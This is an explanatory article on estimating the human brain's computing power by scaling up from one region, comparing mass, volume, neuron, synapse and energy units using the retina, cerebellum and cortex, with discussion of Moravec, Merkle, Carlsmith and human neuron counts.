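# Scaling compute estimates from one brain region to the whole brain: volume, mass, neurons or synapses

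## What does scaling up from one brain region assume?

Estimates of the human brain's computing power are estimates of how fast a computer would have to run to perform the tasks a brain can. Nobody can measure this speed directly in the brain, because the brain does not do arithmetic on stored numbers as a computer does. One indirect method starts from a small part of the nervous system whose work engineers can already reproduce in software, at least roughly. The estimator multiplies the computing power the software needs by how many times larger the whole brain is than that part.

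The roboticist Hans Moravec applied this method to the retina, the sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, in a 1988 book. Merkle (1989) made a similar calculation in *Energy Limits to the Computational Power of the Human Brain*, and in 2005 the inventor Ray Kurzweil applied the method to sound localisation and to a simulated patch of the cerebellum. Carlsmith (2020) gives the fullest treatment in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy that calls this the "functional method" and compares it with three others.

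AI forecasters want a compute estimate for the whole brain so they can compare hardware with it. Moravec and Kurzweil combined such estimates with the falling price of computing to predict when a machine of human capacity would become affordable. In her 2020 forecast, known as Biological Anchors, Ajeya Cotra used brain estimates to project how much computing it would take to train such a machine, and *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) still takes its human benchmark from Carlsmith.

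### The vocabulary

Most recent estimates measure computing power in FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second. A floating-point operation is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. A V100 graphics processor, which cost about $10,000 in 2020, could do up to 10¹⁴ (100 trillion) of them a second. Older sources count instructions or "calculations" per second instead, and converting these to FLOP/s is imprecise, so figures from the 1980s and the 2020s are only roughly comparable. FLOP/s also don't measure memory or how fast data moves around the machine. A real computer needs enough of both, and Carlsmith assumes that it has them.

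A neuron is a cell that specialises in sending and receiving signals. Branches called dendrites collect signals from other neurons, and a long fibre called the axon carries electrical pulses away. A synapse is the place where a signal passes from the end of an axon to another cell. Carlsmith uses figures of about 100 billion neurons (rounded from 86 billion) and 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ synapses for the human brain. Dividing the synapse count by 86 billion gives roughly 1,000 to 12,000 synapses per neuron.

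According to the Dana Foundation's *Neuroanatomy* (2023), the brain's grey matter consists of the cell bodies and dendrites of neurons together with support cells, while its white matter consists of axons in a fatty insulating sheath. This wiring adds a good deal to the brain's weight and volume but almost nothing to its neuron count, which is one reason why scaling by weight or volume can give a different result from scaling by neuron count.

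A few brain structures recur in these estimates. The retina does the first stage of visual processing and sends the results down the optic nerve through about a million output neurons, called ganglion cells. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, treats it as an outlying part of the brain that is convenient to study because of its position at the edge and its relatively straightforward function. The cerebral cortex is the folded outer sheet of the brain. Published weights for the cortex usually include the white matter beneath it, and together the two make up about 80% of the brain's mass. Within the cortex, the primary visual cortex, or V1, is the first area to receive signals from the eyes. Association cortex consists of areas that combine information from several senses or serve planning and language.

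The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, coordinates movement and helps with learning movements such as those used in playing the piano or tennis, according to *Brain Basics*, a fact sheet from the US neurological institute NINDS. It holds about 80% of the brain's neurons but makes up only about 10% of the brain's mass. Most of these neurons are granule cells, which are very small and receive only a few inputs each.

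### The formula

Call the part of the nervous system whose work a machine can match the reference region. The scaling unit is whatever quantity the estimator uses to compare that region with the whole brain: volume, mass, neurons, synapses or energy use. The calculation is then

**whole-brain compute = compute for the reference region × (amount of the scaling unit in the brain ÷ amount in the region)**

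The term in brackets is the scaling factor. As an invented example, suppose a machine needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s to match a region that holds 2% of the brain's neurons. The scaling factor is then 50, and the estimate for the whole brain is 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s.

Scaling up from one brain region assumes that compute per unit is the same throughout the brain. The calculation is equivalent to dividing the region's compute by the amount of the unit in the region, which gives FLOP/s per gram or per neuron, for example, and then multiplying by the amount in the whole brain. It therefore applies the reference region's rate to every gram or neuron in the brain.

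Moravec wrote that robot vision programs and the retina do similar things, which provides "a rough conversion factor" between nerve tissue and computers. He calculated that if 100 trillion instructions per second could do the work of 100 billion neurons, one neuron would correspond to about 1,000 instructions per second. He thought this was probably too little to simulate an actual neuron, which can produce a thousand finely timed pulses in a second. His figure describes efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons achieve together. Compute per unit is therefore an estimate of the computing needed to match the tissue's results, and it need not describe what any single cell does.

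The formula gives the right answer whenever the reference region's compute per unit equals the brain's average, even if other regions lie above or below it. But anyone who knew that average could calculate the whole brain's compute without a reference region. An estimate therefore needs some other reason to think the reference region is typical, and the usual one is that nervous tissue is much the same throughout the brain.

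The compute figure for the region also assumes that the machine does all of the region's work. Carlsmith observes that the method best fits an older picture of the brain, in which each region has one job. Several of the neuroscientists he interviewed thought that picture was wrong. In mice, for instance, much of the activity in V1 reflects how the animal is moving, not only what it sees. If a region does three jobs and the machine does only one of them, the figure for the region may be too low even before scaling.

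### Why two units give two answers

Merkle proposed multiplying the retina's computing power by "the ratio of brain size to retinal size", where size means the number of nerve cells. When Moravec wrote in 1998 that the brain is a certain number of times "as large as" the retina, he meant volume. Both are natural meanings of size, but they give different ratios.

The gap between them follows an exact rule. Write *C* for the compute that matches the region, *N* for a number of neurons and *M* for a mass. Then:

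- estimate by neurons = *C* × (*N* of brain ÷ *N* of region)
- estimate by mass = *C* × (*M* of brain ÷ *M* of region)

Divide the top line by the bottom one. *C* cancels, and the remaining terms regroup into neurons per gram, or neuron density:

**estimate by neurons ÷ estimate by mass = neuron density of the brain ÷ neuron density of the region**

Scaling by mass and scaling by neurons agree only if the region has as many neurons per gram as the brain as a whole. If the region is denser, scaling by mass gives the higher estimate; if it is sparser, scaling by neurons does. The ratio between the two estimates depends only on anatomy, not on *C*, so better software or a more careful count of its operations cannot narrow the gap.

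The same derivation works for any pair of units. The difference between scaling by synapses and by neurons depends on the number of synapses per neuron, and the difference between scaling by energy and by mass depends on watts per gram. Scaling by volume or by mass almost always gives similar estimates, because brain tissue has about the same density throughout. Carlsmith's scaling factors for the retina, for example, are the same for both.

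Moravec's estimate for the whole brain rose tenfold when he changed how he scaled up from the retina, while his estimate for the retina stayed at a billion operations per second. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec 2004), he recalls that he first scaled by neuron count and got 10 trillion operations per second for the whole brain. In the 1990s he switched to volume, because brain neurons tend to be much larger than retinal ones, and got 100 trillion.

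A toy brain with invented numbers shows why the choice of scaling measure matters. It weighs 1,000 grams and has 1,000 million neurons, an average of 1 million per gram. It has two parts, one dense with neurons and one sparse. A machine needs 100 FLOP/s to match each part, so the correct estimate for the whole brain is 200 FLOP/s.

| Reference region | Mass | Neurons | Neurons per gram | Compute to match it | Whole brain, scaled by neurons | Whole brain, scaled by mass |
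|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense part | 200 g | 800 million | 4 million | 100 FLOP/s | 125 FLOP/s | 500 FLOP/s |
| Sparse part | 800 g | 200 million | 0.25 million | 100 FLOP/s | 500 FLOP/s | 125 FLOP/s |

The dense part has four times the average density, so its estimate by neurons is a quarter of its estimate by mass. For the sparse part, which is below the average density, the estimate by neurons is the higher one. None of the four estimates equals 200, because neither compute per neuron nor compute per gram is constant in this brain.

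Now suppose an engineer can match only the dense part, as is usually the case. Scaling up from it gives 125 FLOP/s by neurons and 500 by mass, and which is right depends on the unmeasured sparse part. If the sparse part needs 25 FLOP/s, compute per neuron is constant and 125 is correct. If it needs 400, compute per gram is constant and 500 is correct. If it does something much harder and needs 10,000, the total is 10,100 and both estimates are far too low. The range between the two estimates is therefore not a margin of error, because the true total can lie well outside it. The estimates can also agree and still be wrong. A region of average density gives the same answer by neurons and by mass, but that answer is too low if the region's work is unusually easy.

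Choosing a scaling unit means making a claim about brain tissue that nobody has yet matched with a machine. Matching a second region with a different density would test that claim, because the right unit should give the same whole-brain total from both regions.

### Enough compute, and the least that would do

Even with a perfect scaling factor, we wouldn't know whether the resulting estimate was the minimum compute needed or just an amount that is enough. Carlsmith illustrates this with someone who wants to build a brick bridge across a river and wonders whether there are enough bricks. Only one such bridge exists, and it contains 100,000 bricks. That many is evidently enough, but a cleverer design might use far fewer, and the builder can't tell how few by counting the bricks in the existing bridge.

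An estimate scaled up from one region is also only evidence that a certain amount of compute is enough, given the right software. It doesn't establish a minimum, because another program might match the region with less. Carlsmith's overall conclusion takes this form too, though it relies more on modelling the brain's cells and synapses than on scaling up from regions. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to perform tasks as well as the human brain, and unlikely (under 10%) that more than 10²¹ is required. He declines to call any figure the brain's "equivalent" in FLOP/s, because he thinks the question has no clear meaning, like asking how many bricks a steel bridge is equivalent to.

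An estimate that aims only for enough compute can assume that the rest of the brain needs, on average, no more compute per gram or per neuron than the reference region. This is a weaker assumption than needing the same amount. But the program must then do everything the reference region does, which is a weakness of the early retina estimates. Moravec's covers the detection of edges and motion, but the retina also anticipates movement and adapts to changes in light, among other things.

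How far the minimum compute lies below a sufficient amount is a matter of opinion. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who advised on Carlsmith's report, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to the best possible and use most of its resources. If so, the brain's compute would be evidence about the minimum. Carlsmith did not pursue the idea. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of automation by AI, starts from Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, raises it by one to two orders of magnitude on the ground that the brain is highly efficient, and treats the result as the minimum needed to run the hardest tasks, with two orders of magnitude of uncertainty either way. That may be a reasonable guess about the software people will actually write, but the brain figures alone do not justify treating an estimate of sufficient compute as an estimate of necessary compute.

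"Given the right software" is a demanding condition. A modern AI system gets its software from training, which involves running the system many times and takes far more computation than using it. One image classifier that Carlsmith cites takes about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture and took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many. A machine that exceeds the brain's estimated FLOP/s may therefore have no useful software to run.

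Cotra tried to account for training in a forecast that put human-level AI in the 2050s, which now looks decades too late. *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, a 2026 review, attributes the error mainly to the assumption that training methods would become about 30% more efficient each year, when the real gain was nearer 200%. A reply, *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors*, argues that the hard part was estimating how much compute human-level AI requires, and that Cotra got this seriously wrong.

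## How much does the answer from the retina change with the scaling unit?

Moravec's estimate for the retina fits on one line:

**1,000,000 ganglion cells × 100 instructions × 10 times a second = 10⁹ instructions per second**

Each ganglion cell carries information about one small patch of the image. Moravec worked on robot vision, where a program needs about 100 instructions to detect an edge or a movement in a comparable patch of video. He assumed ten images a second because people stop being able to tell separate pictures apart at roughly that rate.

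Carlsmith tried five units for scaling from the retina to the brain. The table gives his factor for each unit, the amounts behind it, and Moravec's billion multiplied by that factor.

| Scaling unit | Whole brain | Retina | Scaling factor | Whole-brain estimate (operations per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 1,500 g | 0.4 g or 0.02 g | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
| Volume | 1,400 to 1,500 cm³ | 0.4 cm³ or about 0.015 cm³ | 4 × 10³ to 10⁵ | 4 × 10¹² to 10¹⁴ |
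| Neurons | 10¹¹ | 10⁸ or 10⁷ | 10³ to 10⁴ | 10¹² to 10¹³ |
| Synapses | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ | 10⁹ | 10⁵ to 10⁶ | 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ |
| Energy use | 14.6 W | 0.0034 W | 4 × 10³ | 4 × 10¹² |

The results range from 10¹² to 10¹⁵ operations per second, and this thousandfold range comes entirely from the scaling factor. The range is just as wide when Carlsmith applies the same factors to neural-network models of the retina, which need far more than a billion operations per second.

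Uncertainty about the brain explains little of this, except in the synapse row. Carlsmith cites brain weights from about 1,000 to 2,000 grams and neuron counts that vary by 10 to 50% within a species. The disagreements about the retina are much larger.

### What a retina weighs

The two ends of the mass row come from two estimates of the retina's weight, one 20 times the other. In a 2010 book, the engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar took the retina to have an area of 2,500 mm² and an average thickness of 0.16 mm. That makes 0.4 cm³, or 0.4 grams at the density of water, so a 1,500-gram brain is 3,750 times heavier. In *Rise of the Robots*, a 2008 article for *Scientific American*, Moravec gave 0.02 grams, which makes the brain 75,000 times heavier. He rounded the result for the whole brain up to 10¹⁴.

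The estimates of the retina's weight differ because they include different parts of it. Moravec described the retina as half a millimetre thick and about two centimetres across, and made up mostly of light-sensing cells. He counted only the circuitry that detects edges and motion, which takes up a tenth of a millimetre of that thickness. Had he counted the full thickness, his figure for the retina's weight would have been five times as large, and his estimate for the brain would have been one fifth as large.

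This choice explains a small part of the gap with Sarpeshkar, because Sarpeshkar's entire retina is only 1.6 times as thick as Moravec's layer of circuitry. Most of the gap comes from the area. Moravec's flat disc, two centimetres across, covers 314 mm², about an eighth of Sarpeshkar's 2,500 mm². The rest comes from loose rounding, since a layer of 314 mm² by 0.1 mm would weigh 0.03 grams, not 0.02.

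Neither area looks right. A human eyeball is about 24 mm across, so its whole surface is about 1,800 mm², which is less than the 2,500 mm² Sarpeshkar gives for the retina alone. The retina lines roughly the back two-thirds of the eye, or about 1,200 mm², so Sarpeshkar's figure would be about right for two retinas. If he did count both eyes (this is a guess), the low factor in the table is the size of the brain divided by the size of two retinas, but it is multiplied by the compute for only one. Moravec's disc has only about a quarter of the area it should have, perhaps because he pictured the retina as flat rather than curved.

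Moravec's figure for the thickness of the circuitry is better supported. *Variability in Retinal Neuron Populations and Associated Variations in Mass Transport Systems*, a 2022 review by Zouache, reports that one set of blood vessels feeds the inner half to two-thirds of the human retina, where most of the neurons that process the image lie. Another set feeds the outer part, which consists mainly of photoreceptors, the cells that detect light. Half to two-thirds of Sarpeshkar's 0.16 mm is 0.08 to 0.11 mm, close to Moravec's tenth of a millimetre.

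A retina with an area of 1,200 mm² and a thickness of 0.16 mm weighs about 0.19 grams, of which the circuitry makes up about 0.12 grams. The brain is about 12,500 times as heavy as the circuitry and 7,800 times as heavy as the whole retina, both far below 100,000.

Scaling by volume has the same problem. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Moravec wrote that the 1,500 cm³ brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which implies a retina of 0.015 cm³. In the same passage he described the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick. A full square centimetre at that thickness would be 0.05 cm³, which would make the ratio 30,000. By 2008 he was using a wider retina but counting only a fifth of its thickness. The two changes roughly cancelled, so his compute estimate for the brain stayed at 10¹⁴.

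### Which cells to count

The neuron row depends on whether photoreceptors count as retinal neurons. Stephen Baccus, a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith interviewed, gave round numbers of 95 million rods (for dim light), 5 million cones (for bright light) and "something like 10 million other cells". Zouache also gives a count of about 100 million photoreceptors, 95% of them rods, and about a million ganglion cells, which supports the first number in Moravec's calculation.

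Here is what happens to Moravec's billion when the brain has 86 billion neurons:

| Retinal cells counted | Number | Scaling factor | Whole-brain estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | 110 million | 780 | 8 × 10¹¹ |
| All except rods | 15 million | 5,700 | 6 × 10¹² |
| All except rods and cones | 10 million | 8,600 | 9 × 10¹² |

Baccus suggested to Carlsmith that in bright light it may make more sense to count only the cones among the photoreceptors. That choice alone raises the estimate sevenfold.

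The count of other cells is the least reliable number here. Carlsmith uses 10 million to get his factor of 10,000, but in the same note he writes of "tens of millions" of neurons that are not photoreceptors. With 30 million, the factor in the last row would be about 2,900 and the estimate 3 × 10¹². The upper estimate in the neuron row therefore depends on a round number from an interview, and a proper count of these cells could lower that estimate by a factor of three or more.

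The largest uncertainty in Merkle's 1989 calculation was the number of nerve cells in the brain. Merkle assumed that each ganglion cell's output takes about 100 additions, repeated 100 times a second, so a million ganglion cells need 10¹⁰ additions per second. He estimated that the retina has 10⁸ nerve cells and used a textbook range of 10¹⁰ to 10¹² for the brain. The brain therefore had 100 to 10,000 times as many nerve cells as the retina, which gave it a capacity of 10¹² to 10¹⁴ operations per second.

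That hundredfold range comes entirely from the textbook's uncertainty about the number of neurons in the brain. With the modern count of 86 billion, the ratio is 860 and Merkle's answer becomes about 9 × 10¹².

### Synapses and energy

Scaling by synapses gives the highest estimates in the table, but the retinal synapse count they rely on is hard to check. Sarpeshkar lists about a billion synapses in the retina, and Carlsmith says he is not sure where the number came from. The closest thing to a source is in Sarpeshkar's book, where he thanks the neuroscientist Simon Laughlin for helping to estimate the number.

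A billion synapses is about nine per retinal cell with photoreceptors included, or 100 per cell without them. Neurons in the brain have 1,000 to 12,000 each. Baccus told Carlsmith that the cortex is more highly connected than the retina, so a gap in this direction is believable, but its size is less certain. If the retina had ten billion synapses, both ends of the synapse row would fall tenfold, to 10¹³ and 10¹⁴.

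Sarpeshkar based his own estimate of the retina's computing power on the same count of a billion synapses. He assumed at least one multiplication per synapse about 12 times a second, which gives roughly 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Scaling this estimate by synapses means dividing by the same billion and multiplying by the brain's synapse count, so the retina's synapse count cancels out. The result is 12 times the brain's synapse count, or about 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. This may be a reasonable way to estimate the brain's computing power, but it uses no information about the retina except the assumed rate per synapse.

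The energy figure is easier to trace. Sarpeshkar multiplied 0.2 grams of rods, half of his 0.4-gram figure for the retina, by the rate at which rods use chemical fuel in the dark, and got 2.1 milliwatts. He assumed that the inner half of the retina uses energy at the same rate, which brought the total to 4.2 milliwatts. He then averaged this with another figure, 2.6 milliwatts, to get 3.4 milliwatts. For the brain, he used a 1997 estimate of 14.6 watts by the anthropologist Leslie Aiello. The ratio of brain to retina is about 4,300, which Carlsmith rounds to 4,000.

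Energy therefore can't serve as an independent check on mass, since much of the retina's energy figure depends on the same 0.4 grams. On these numbers, a gram of retina uses 8.5 milliwatts and a gram of brain 9.7, so scaling by energy must give almost the same answer as scaling by mass. The brain's power use is also less certain than the single entry in the table suggests. Merkle gives about 25 watts, which would raise the factor to about 7,000.

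### One boundary for the compute and the unit

Moravec's program starts from a video image, so a camera has already turned light into signals, as photoreceptors do in the retina. The hundred instructions cover the work of the neurons that process those signals, so the scaling unit should include those neurons and leave out the photoreceptors.

Including the photoreceptors in the neuron count divides the compute among an extra 100 million cells that did none of the work being counted. Compute per neuron falls from 100 instructions per second to about 9, and the whole-brain estimate falls by the same proportion. Merkle's calculation has this mismatch. He counted the additions needed to compare the light at the centre of a patch with the light around it, which the processing neurons do, but he divided by all 10⁸ cells. Dividing by 10 million cells would raise his answer from 9 × 10¹² to about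 9 × 10¹³.

Carlsmith's table mixes estimates that count the photoreceptors as part of the retina with estimates that don't. Moravec's 0.02 grams leaves them out, while Sarpeshkar's 0.4 grams includes them. The range in the neuron row includes them at only one end, and the energy row includes their consumption. Part of the spread between the units therefore comes from differences in what counts as the retina.

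The next table repeats the calculation for the processing layers only. It uses the corrected area of 1,200 mm², Moravec's thickness of 0.1 mm, Baccus's 10 million cells, and Sarpeshkar's energy rate of 2.1 milliwatts for 0.2 grams. The values for the whole brain are still 1,500 grams, 86 billion neurons and 14.6 watts.

| Scaling unit | Amount in the processing layers | Scaling factor | Whole-brain estimate |
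|---|---|---|---|
| Mass | 0.12 g | 12,500 | 1.3 × 10¹³ |
| Neurons | 10 million | 8,600 | 9 × 10¹² |
| Energy use | 0.0013 W | 12,000 | 1.2 × 10¹³ |
| Synapses | at most 10⁹ | at least 10⁵ | at least 10¹⁴ |

Scaling by mass, neurons or energy now gives answers within a factor of two of each other, whereas Carlsmith's scaling factors for them differed by up to a factor of a hundred. The energy row adds little because it follows from the mass row, with energy use per gram nearly equal in the two tissues. But mass and neurons rest on separate measurements, and they agree because the processing layers have about 83 million neurons per gram and the whole brain has about 57 million. The whole retina, including its photoreceptors, has about 570 million. On these figures, photoreceptors account for most of the difference in neuron density between the retina and the brain.

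This agreement is sensitive to the assumed number of neurons. If the processing layers contain 30 million neurons instead of 10 million, the estimate by neurons drops to 3 × 10¹² and the two estimates differ by a factor of four. Even if they agreed exactly, 10¹³ could still be wrong for the brain.

Synapses remain the outlier. A tighter boundary can only widen the gap, because it leaves the same number of synapses or fewer in the retina. Once the photoreceptors are excluded, Moravec's estimate depends most on whether it is scaled by synapses or by one of the other units, and the synapse factor depends on the count that nobody has traced.

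Moravec left out adaptation to changes in light, which begins in the photoreceptors and covers a range of brightness of about a billion to one, according to a 2010 review by the neuroscientists Tim Gollisch and Markus Meister that Carlsmith quotes. A program that included this adaptation would reproduce some of what the photoreceptors do, so its compute should be scaled up from a measurement of the retina that includes them.

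The cell count and the energy figure must also be for the same lighting. Sarpeshkar's energy figure is for a retina in the dark, while the case for ignoring rods applies to bright light. Combining that figure with a cell count that leaves out rods would therefore mix two different states of the retina.

### How Moravec changed his unit

Moravec recalls that he made his first estimate in the early 1970s by comparing the number of switching operations in the brain with those in computer circuits, and got about 10¹² operations per second. In the mid-1980s he started from the retina instead for his book *Mind Children* (1988) and got 10¹³. *The Universal Robot*, an essay he wrote in 1991, gives the same figures as the book, 10⁹ for the retina and 10¹³ for the brain. By the end of 1997, when he submitted the article on computer hardware that appeared the next year, he was scaling by volume and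 got 10¹⁴. He kept that figure in the first version of *Rise of the Robots*, from December 1999, and again in 2008.

He recalls scaling by neuron count in the 1980s, but that is hard to reconcile with his other numbers. Going from 10⁹ to 10¹³ requires a factor of 10,000, but the counts he published in 1998, 100 billion neurons in the brain and 100 million in the retina, give a factor of 1,000 and an answer of 10¹². He could have reached 10,000 by assuming a brain of 10¹² neurons, the top of the range in Merkle's textbook, or by leaving photoreceptors out of the retina's count.

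Carlsmith instead presents Moravec as favouring mass and volume over neuron count, citing in part a remark on page 59 of the 1988 book that the retina's neurons are "smaller and more tightly packed than average". So Moravec had already noticed the problem with counting neurons, but he had not yet switched to volume. A description of the book on the Social Science Research Council's website says robots will need at least ten trillion calculations per second to come near human equivalence, whereas scaling by volume would have given a hundred trillion. Carlsmith's notes also date to 1988 the sentence about the brain being 100,000 times as large as the retina, which is in the 1998 article.

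The factor of 10,000 is midway, in orders of magnitude, between 1,000 for neurons and 100,000 for volume. The most likely explanation is that the book's figure was a compromise. Moravec would have taken the neuron ratio, raised it because retinal neurons are unusually small, and later remembered the result as a neuron count. This would fit both the remark on page 59 and the figure of ten trillion.

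The good agreement Merkle saw between his own range and Moravec's estimate is partly luck. Merkle's estimate for the retina is ten times Moravec's, because he assumed 100 repetitions a second where Moravec assumed ten. With the modern neuron count, Merkle's scaling factor is about a tenth of Moravec's 10,000, so the two differences cancel and both estimates come out near 10¹³. The choice of repetition rate also matters. Moravec noted in the 1988 book that people can detect flicker up to about 50 flashes a second, and at that rate his estimate for the retina would be five billion instructions per second.

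Anders Sandberg soon objected to the change to volume in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998). He thought the factor of 100,000 was a mistake, since the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and concluded that Moravec's 10¹⁴ might be one or two orders of magnitude "too small". But multiplying the retina estimate of a billion by 1,000 to 10,000 gives 10¹² to 10¹³, so by neuron count Moravec's figure is 10 to 100 times too large.

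Moravec replied that the factor was not a mistake, and that volume or mass is a far better guide than neuron count because evolution should favour computation per volume. By switching to volume, he in effect assumed that a brain neuron does a hundred times as much computation as a retinal one, since he allowed 1,000 instructions per second for each brain neuron and 10 for each of the retina's 100 million cells.

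The tenfold increase hardly changed Moravec's forecast, because the price of computing had been falling faster than he had assumed. In the 1980s, he expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. After the change, he expected a $1,000 computer to reach 10¹⁴ by about 2030.

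## What happens when most neurons sit in a tenth of the brain?

Scaling the retina by mass and by neurons gave similar answers because its processing layers have about 83 million neurons per gram and the whole brain averages about 57 million. But no large part of the human brain is close to that average. The cerebellum has eight times as many neurons per gram, and the cerebral cortex has less than a quarter as many.

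In *Equal numbers of neuronal and nonneuronal cells* (2009), Azevedo, Carvalho and colleagues divided the brains of four men into three parts each and counted the cells in each part. The last column of the table shows their neuron count for each part divided by the part's mass.

| Part | Mass | Share of mass | Neurons | Share of neurons | Neurons per gram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebellum | 154 g | 10% | 69 billion | 80% | 448 million |
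| Cerebral cortex, with its white matter | 1,233 g | 82% | 16.3 billion | 19% | 13 million |
| Everything else | 118 g | 8% | 0.7 billion | under 1% | 6 million |
| Whole brain | 1,509 g | 100% | 86 billion | 100% | 57 million |

"Everything else" means the structures deep inside the brain, such as the thalamus, and most of the brainstem.

A gram of cerebellum holds about 34 times as many neurons as a gram of cortex because its neurons are so much smaller. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* (Herculano-Houzel, Manger and Kaas, 2014) compares brain tissue to a bowl of peaches, where counting the stones in a full bowl gives the average size of a peach. Dividing tissue mass by the number of neurons in the same way gives about 2 billionths of a gram per neuron in the cerebellum and about 75 billionths in the cortex.

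Part of that tissue consists of support cells, called glia, but these hardly affect the comparison. *All brains are made of this* (Mota and Herculano-Houzel, 2014) estimates that neurons usually make up 60 to 80% of the mass of brain tissue. In their model, the average mass of a neuron varies more than 500-fold across the brain structures of 27 mammal species, while that of a glial cell varies only 1.4-fold. Scaling by neurons therefore assigns the same compute to a neuron weighing one or two billionths of a gram as to one weighing about fifty billionths.

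Humans have about four neurons in the cerebellum for every one in the cortex, which is not unusual for a mammal. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues infer that the earliest mammals had about the same ratio.

The ratio of 34 depends partly on whether the cortex's mass includes its white matter. Without white matter, the cortex makes up 42% of the brain's mass, or about 630 grams, and has about 26 million neurons per gram. The cerebellum has 17 times that density, even though its mass still includes some white matter.

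### Counting nuclei instead of cells

The older way to count neurons is to cut tissue into thin slices, count the cells in a sample of the slices under a microscope, and use that count to estimate the total. This is very laborious for a whole human brain because neurons are crowded in some places and sparse in others.

Azevedo and colleagues avoided the problem by destroying the tissue's structure. They used the isotropic fractionator, which two of them, Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent, had introduced in 2005. They hardened each brain in a fixative, cut it up and ground the pieces in a detergent solution, which broke open the cells but left their nuclei intact. They dyed the nuclei with a fluorescent marker and shook the liquid to spread them evenly, so that any drop was a fair sample. They then counted the nuclei in a chamber of known volume and scaled the count up to the total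 volume of liquid. Each cell has one nucleus, so this total is also the number of cells in the tissue.

To tell neurons from other cells, they added an antibody that binds to NeuN, a protein in the nuclei of most neurons. They checked at least 500 nuclei per sample and used the labeled fraction to calculate the number of neurons. A single brain took four to six weeks.

The antibody misses a few kinds of neuron, most importantly Purkinje cells, the large neurons that carry the output of the cerebellum's outer layer. *3D Winding Number*, a paper on automatic cell counting, gives estimates of 14 to 26 million Purkinje cells in humans, so missing them lowers the cerebellum's neuron count by less than 0.04%. The team also left out the medulla, the lowest part of the brainstem, because the autopsies had not cut it at a consistent level.

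### Four brains, and then five more

The four men were 50, 51, 54 and 71 years old, and their brains had between 79 and 95 billion neurons. In *Eighty-six billion and counting*, the mathematician Alain Goriely (2024) reconstructed the four counts from the published average, spread and range. Because the sample was so small, he calculated a wide 95% confidence interval for the average among men, from 73 to 99 billion.

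Goriely found only one other count of neurons in whole human brains, which Lent's group published in 2013. They used the same method on five women aged 71 to 84 and found 62 to 72 billion neurons, with an average of 67 billion. The 95% range for that average is 61 to 73 billion, so the two studies' ranges barely meet. He considers age, sex, brain size and undetected errors in the procedure as possible reasons for the difference, but finds none convincing.

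The women's brains were lighter on average, but among the five women a heavier brain did not mean more neurons. The lightest brain weighed 1,014 grams and had 72 billion neurons, or 71 million per gram, while one of 1,386 grams had 62 billion, or 45 million per gram. The average density of neurons in the brain can be more than 50% higher in one person than in another of the same sex and similar age.

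Lent (2025) replied in *Yes, the human brain has around 86 billion neurons*, which defends the method and the figure, stresses the difficulty of working with human brains after death, and recommends caution in using neuron counts. But even if the method is sound, Goriely's statistical point remains that four brains are too few to estimate an average to within a few billion.

Researchers have counted the neurons of the cortex in many more people, but their averages differ by a factor of two. Pittella (2024), in *The uniqueness of the human brain*, lists four studies:

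| Study | Brains | Method | Average neurons in the cortex | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haug, 1997 | 111 | Slices | 16.5 billion | 10 to 25 billion |
| Pakkenberg and Gundersen, 1997 | 94 | Slices | 21 billion | 14.7 to 32 billion |
| Azevedo and colleagues, 2009 | 4 | Fractionator | 16.3 billion | not listed |
| Castro-Fonseca and colleagues, 2023 | 43 | Fractionator | 10.2 billion | 7.2 to 14.4 billion |

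The 2009 average is higher than the highest of the 43 brains in the 2023 study. Both teams used the fractionator, so the choice of method alone is unlikely to explain the disagreement. *The search for true numbers of neurons and glial cells* (2016), a review of 150 years of cell counting, describes the fractionator as validated. In *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, researchers who counted cells in slices from four Danish brains judged the 2009 figure for the brain outside the cerebellum to be within the normal range.

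For the cerebellum, two older counts from slices gave 70 and 101 billion neurons, so 69 billion may be somewhat low.

These disagreements are small compared with the difference in neuron density between the cerebellum and the cortex. The cerebellum is 26 times as dense as the cortex if the cortex has 21 billion neurons, and 54 times as dense if it has 10.2 billion.

### Scaling up from either side

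With these densities, scaling up from a region of the cerebellum by neuron count gives about an eighth (57 ÷ 448) of the estimate by mass. For a typical region of the cortex, it gives a little over four times (57 ÷ 13) the estimate by mass.

Suppose that one program matches a gram of cerebellum, another matches a gram of cortex, and each needs 10¹⁰ FLOP/s. Scaling by mass gives 1.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s for the whole brain from either program. Scaling by neurons gives 1.9 × 10¹² FLOP/s from the cerebellar program and 6.5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s from the cortical one, which is about 34 times as much.

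The factor of an eighth hardly depends on which cortical count is right, because most of the brain's neurons are in the cerebellum. If the other figures from 2009 are kept fixed, it stays between 1/7.5 and 1/8.5 across the averages that Pittella lists, while the factor for a cortical region varies more, from 3.5 to 6.4. The cortical factor also depends on the particular area, because neuron density differs across the cortex.

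An estimator who starts from the cortex also has to decide whether to count white matter in the region's mass. If the reference region's mass covers only grey matter while the brain's 1,509 grams include everything, the estimate by mass roughly doubles, and the ratio between the two estimates falls from 4.3 to 2.2. The region needs the wiring in white matter to function, so its mass should include a share of it.

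### The cerebellum's share of synapses and energy

Dissolving brain tissue in detergent destroys the synapses, so they can't be counted that way. But a rough count for the cerebellum needs to include only two kinds of cell. A granule cell receives about four inputs. A Purkinje cell has well over 100,000 synapses on its flat fan of dendrites, and AI Impacts' *Scale of the Human Brain* quotes a maximum of 200,000.

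| Cell type | Number | Synapses on each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
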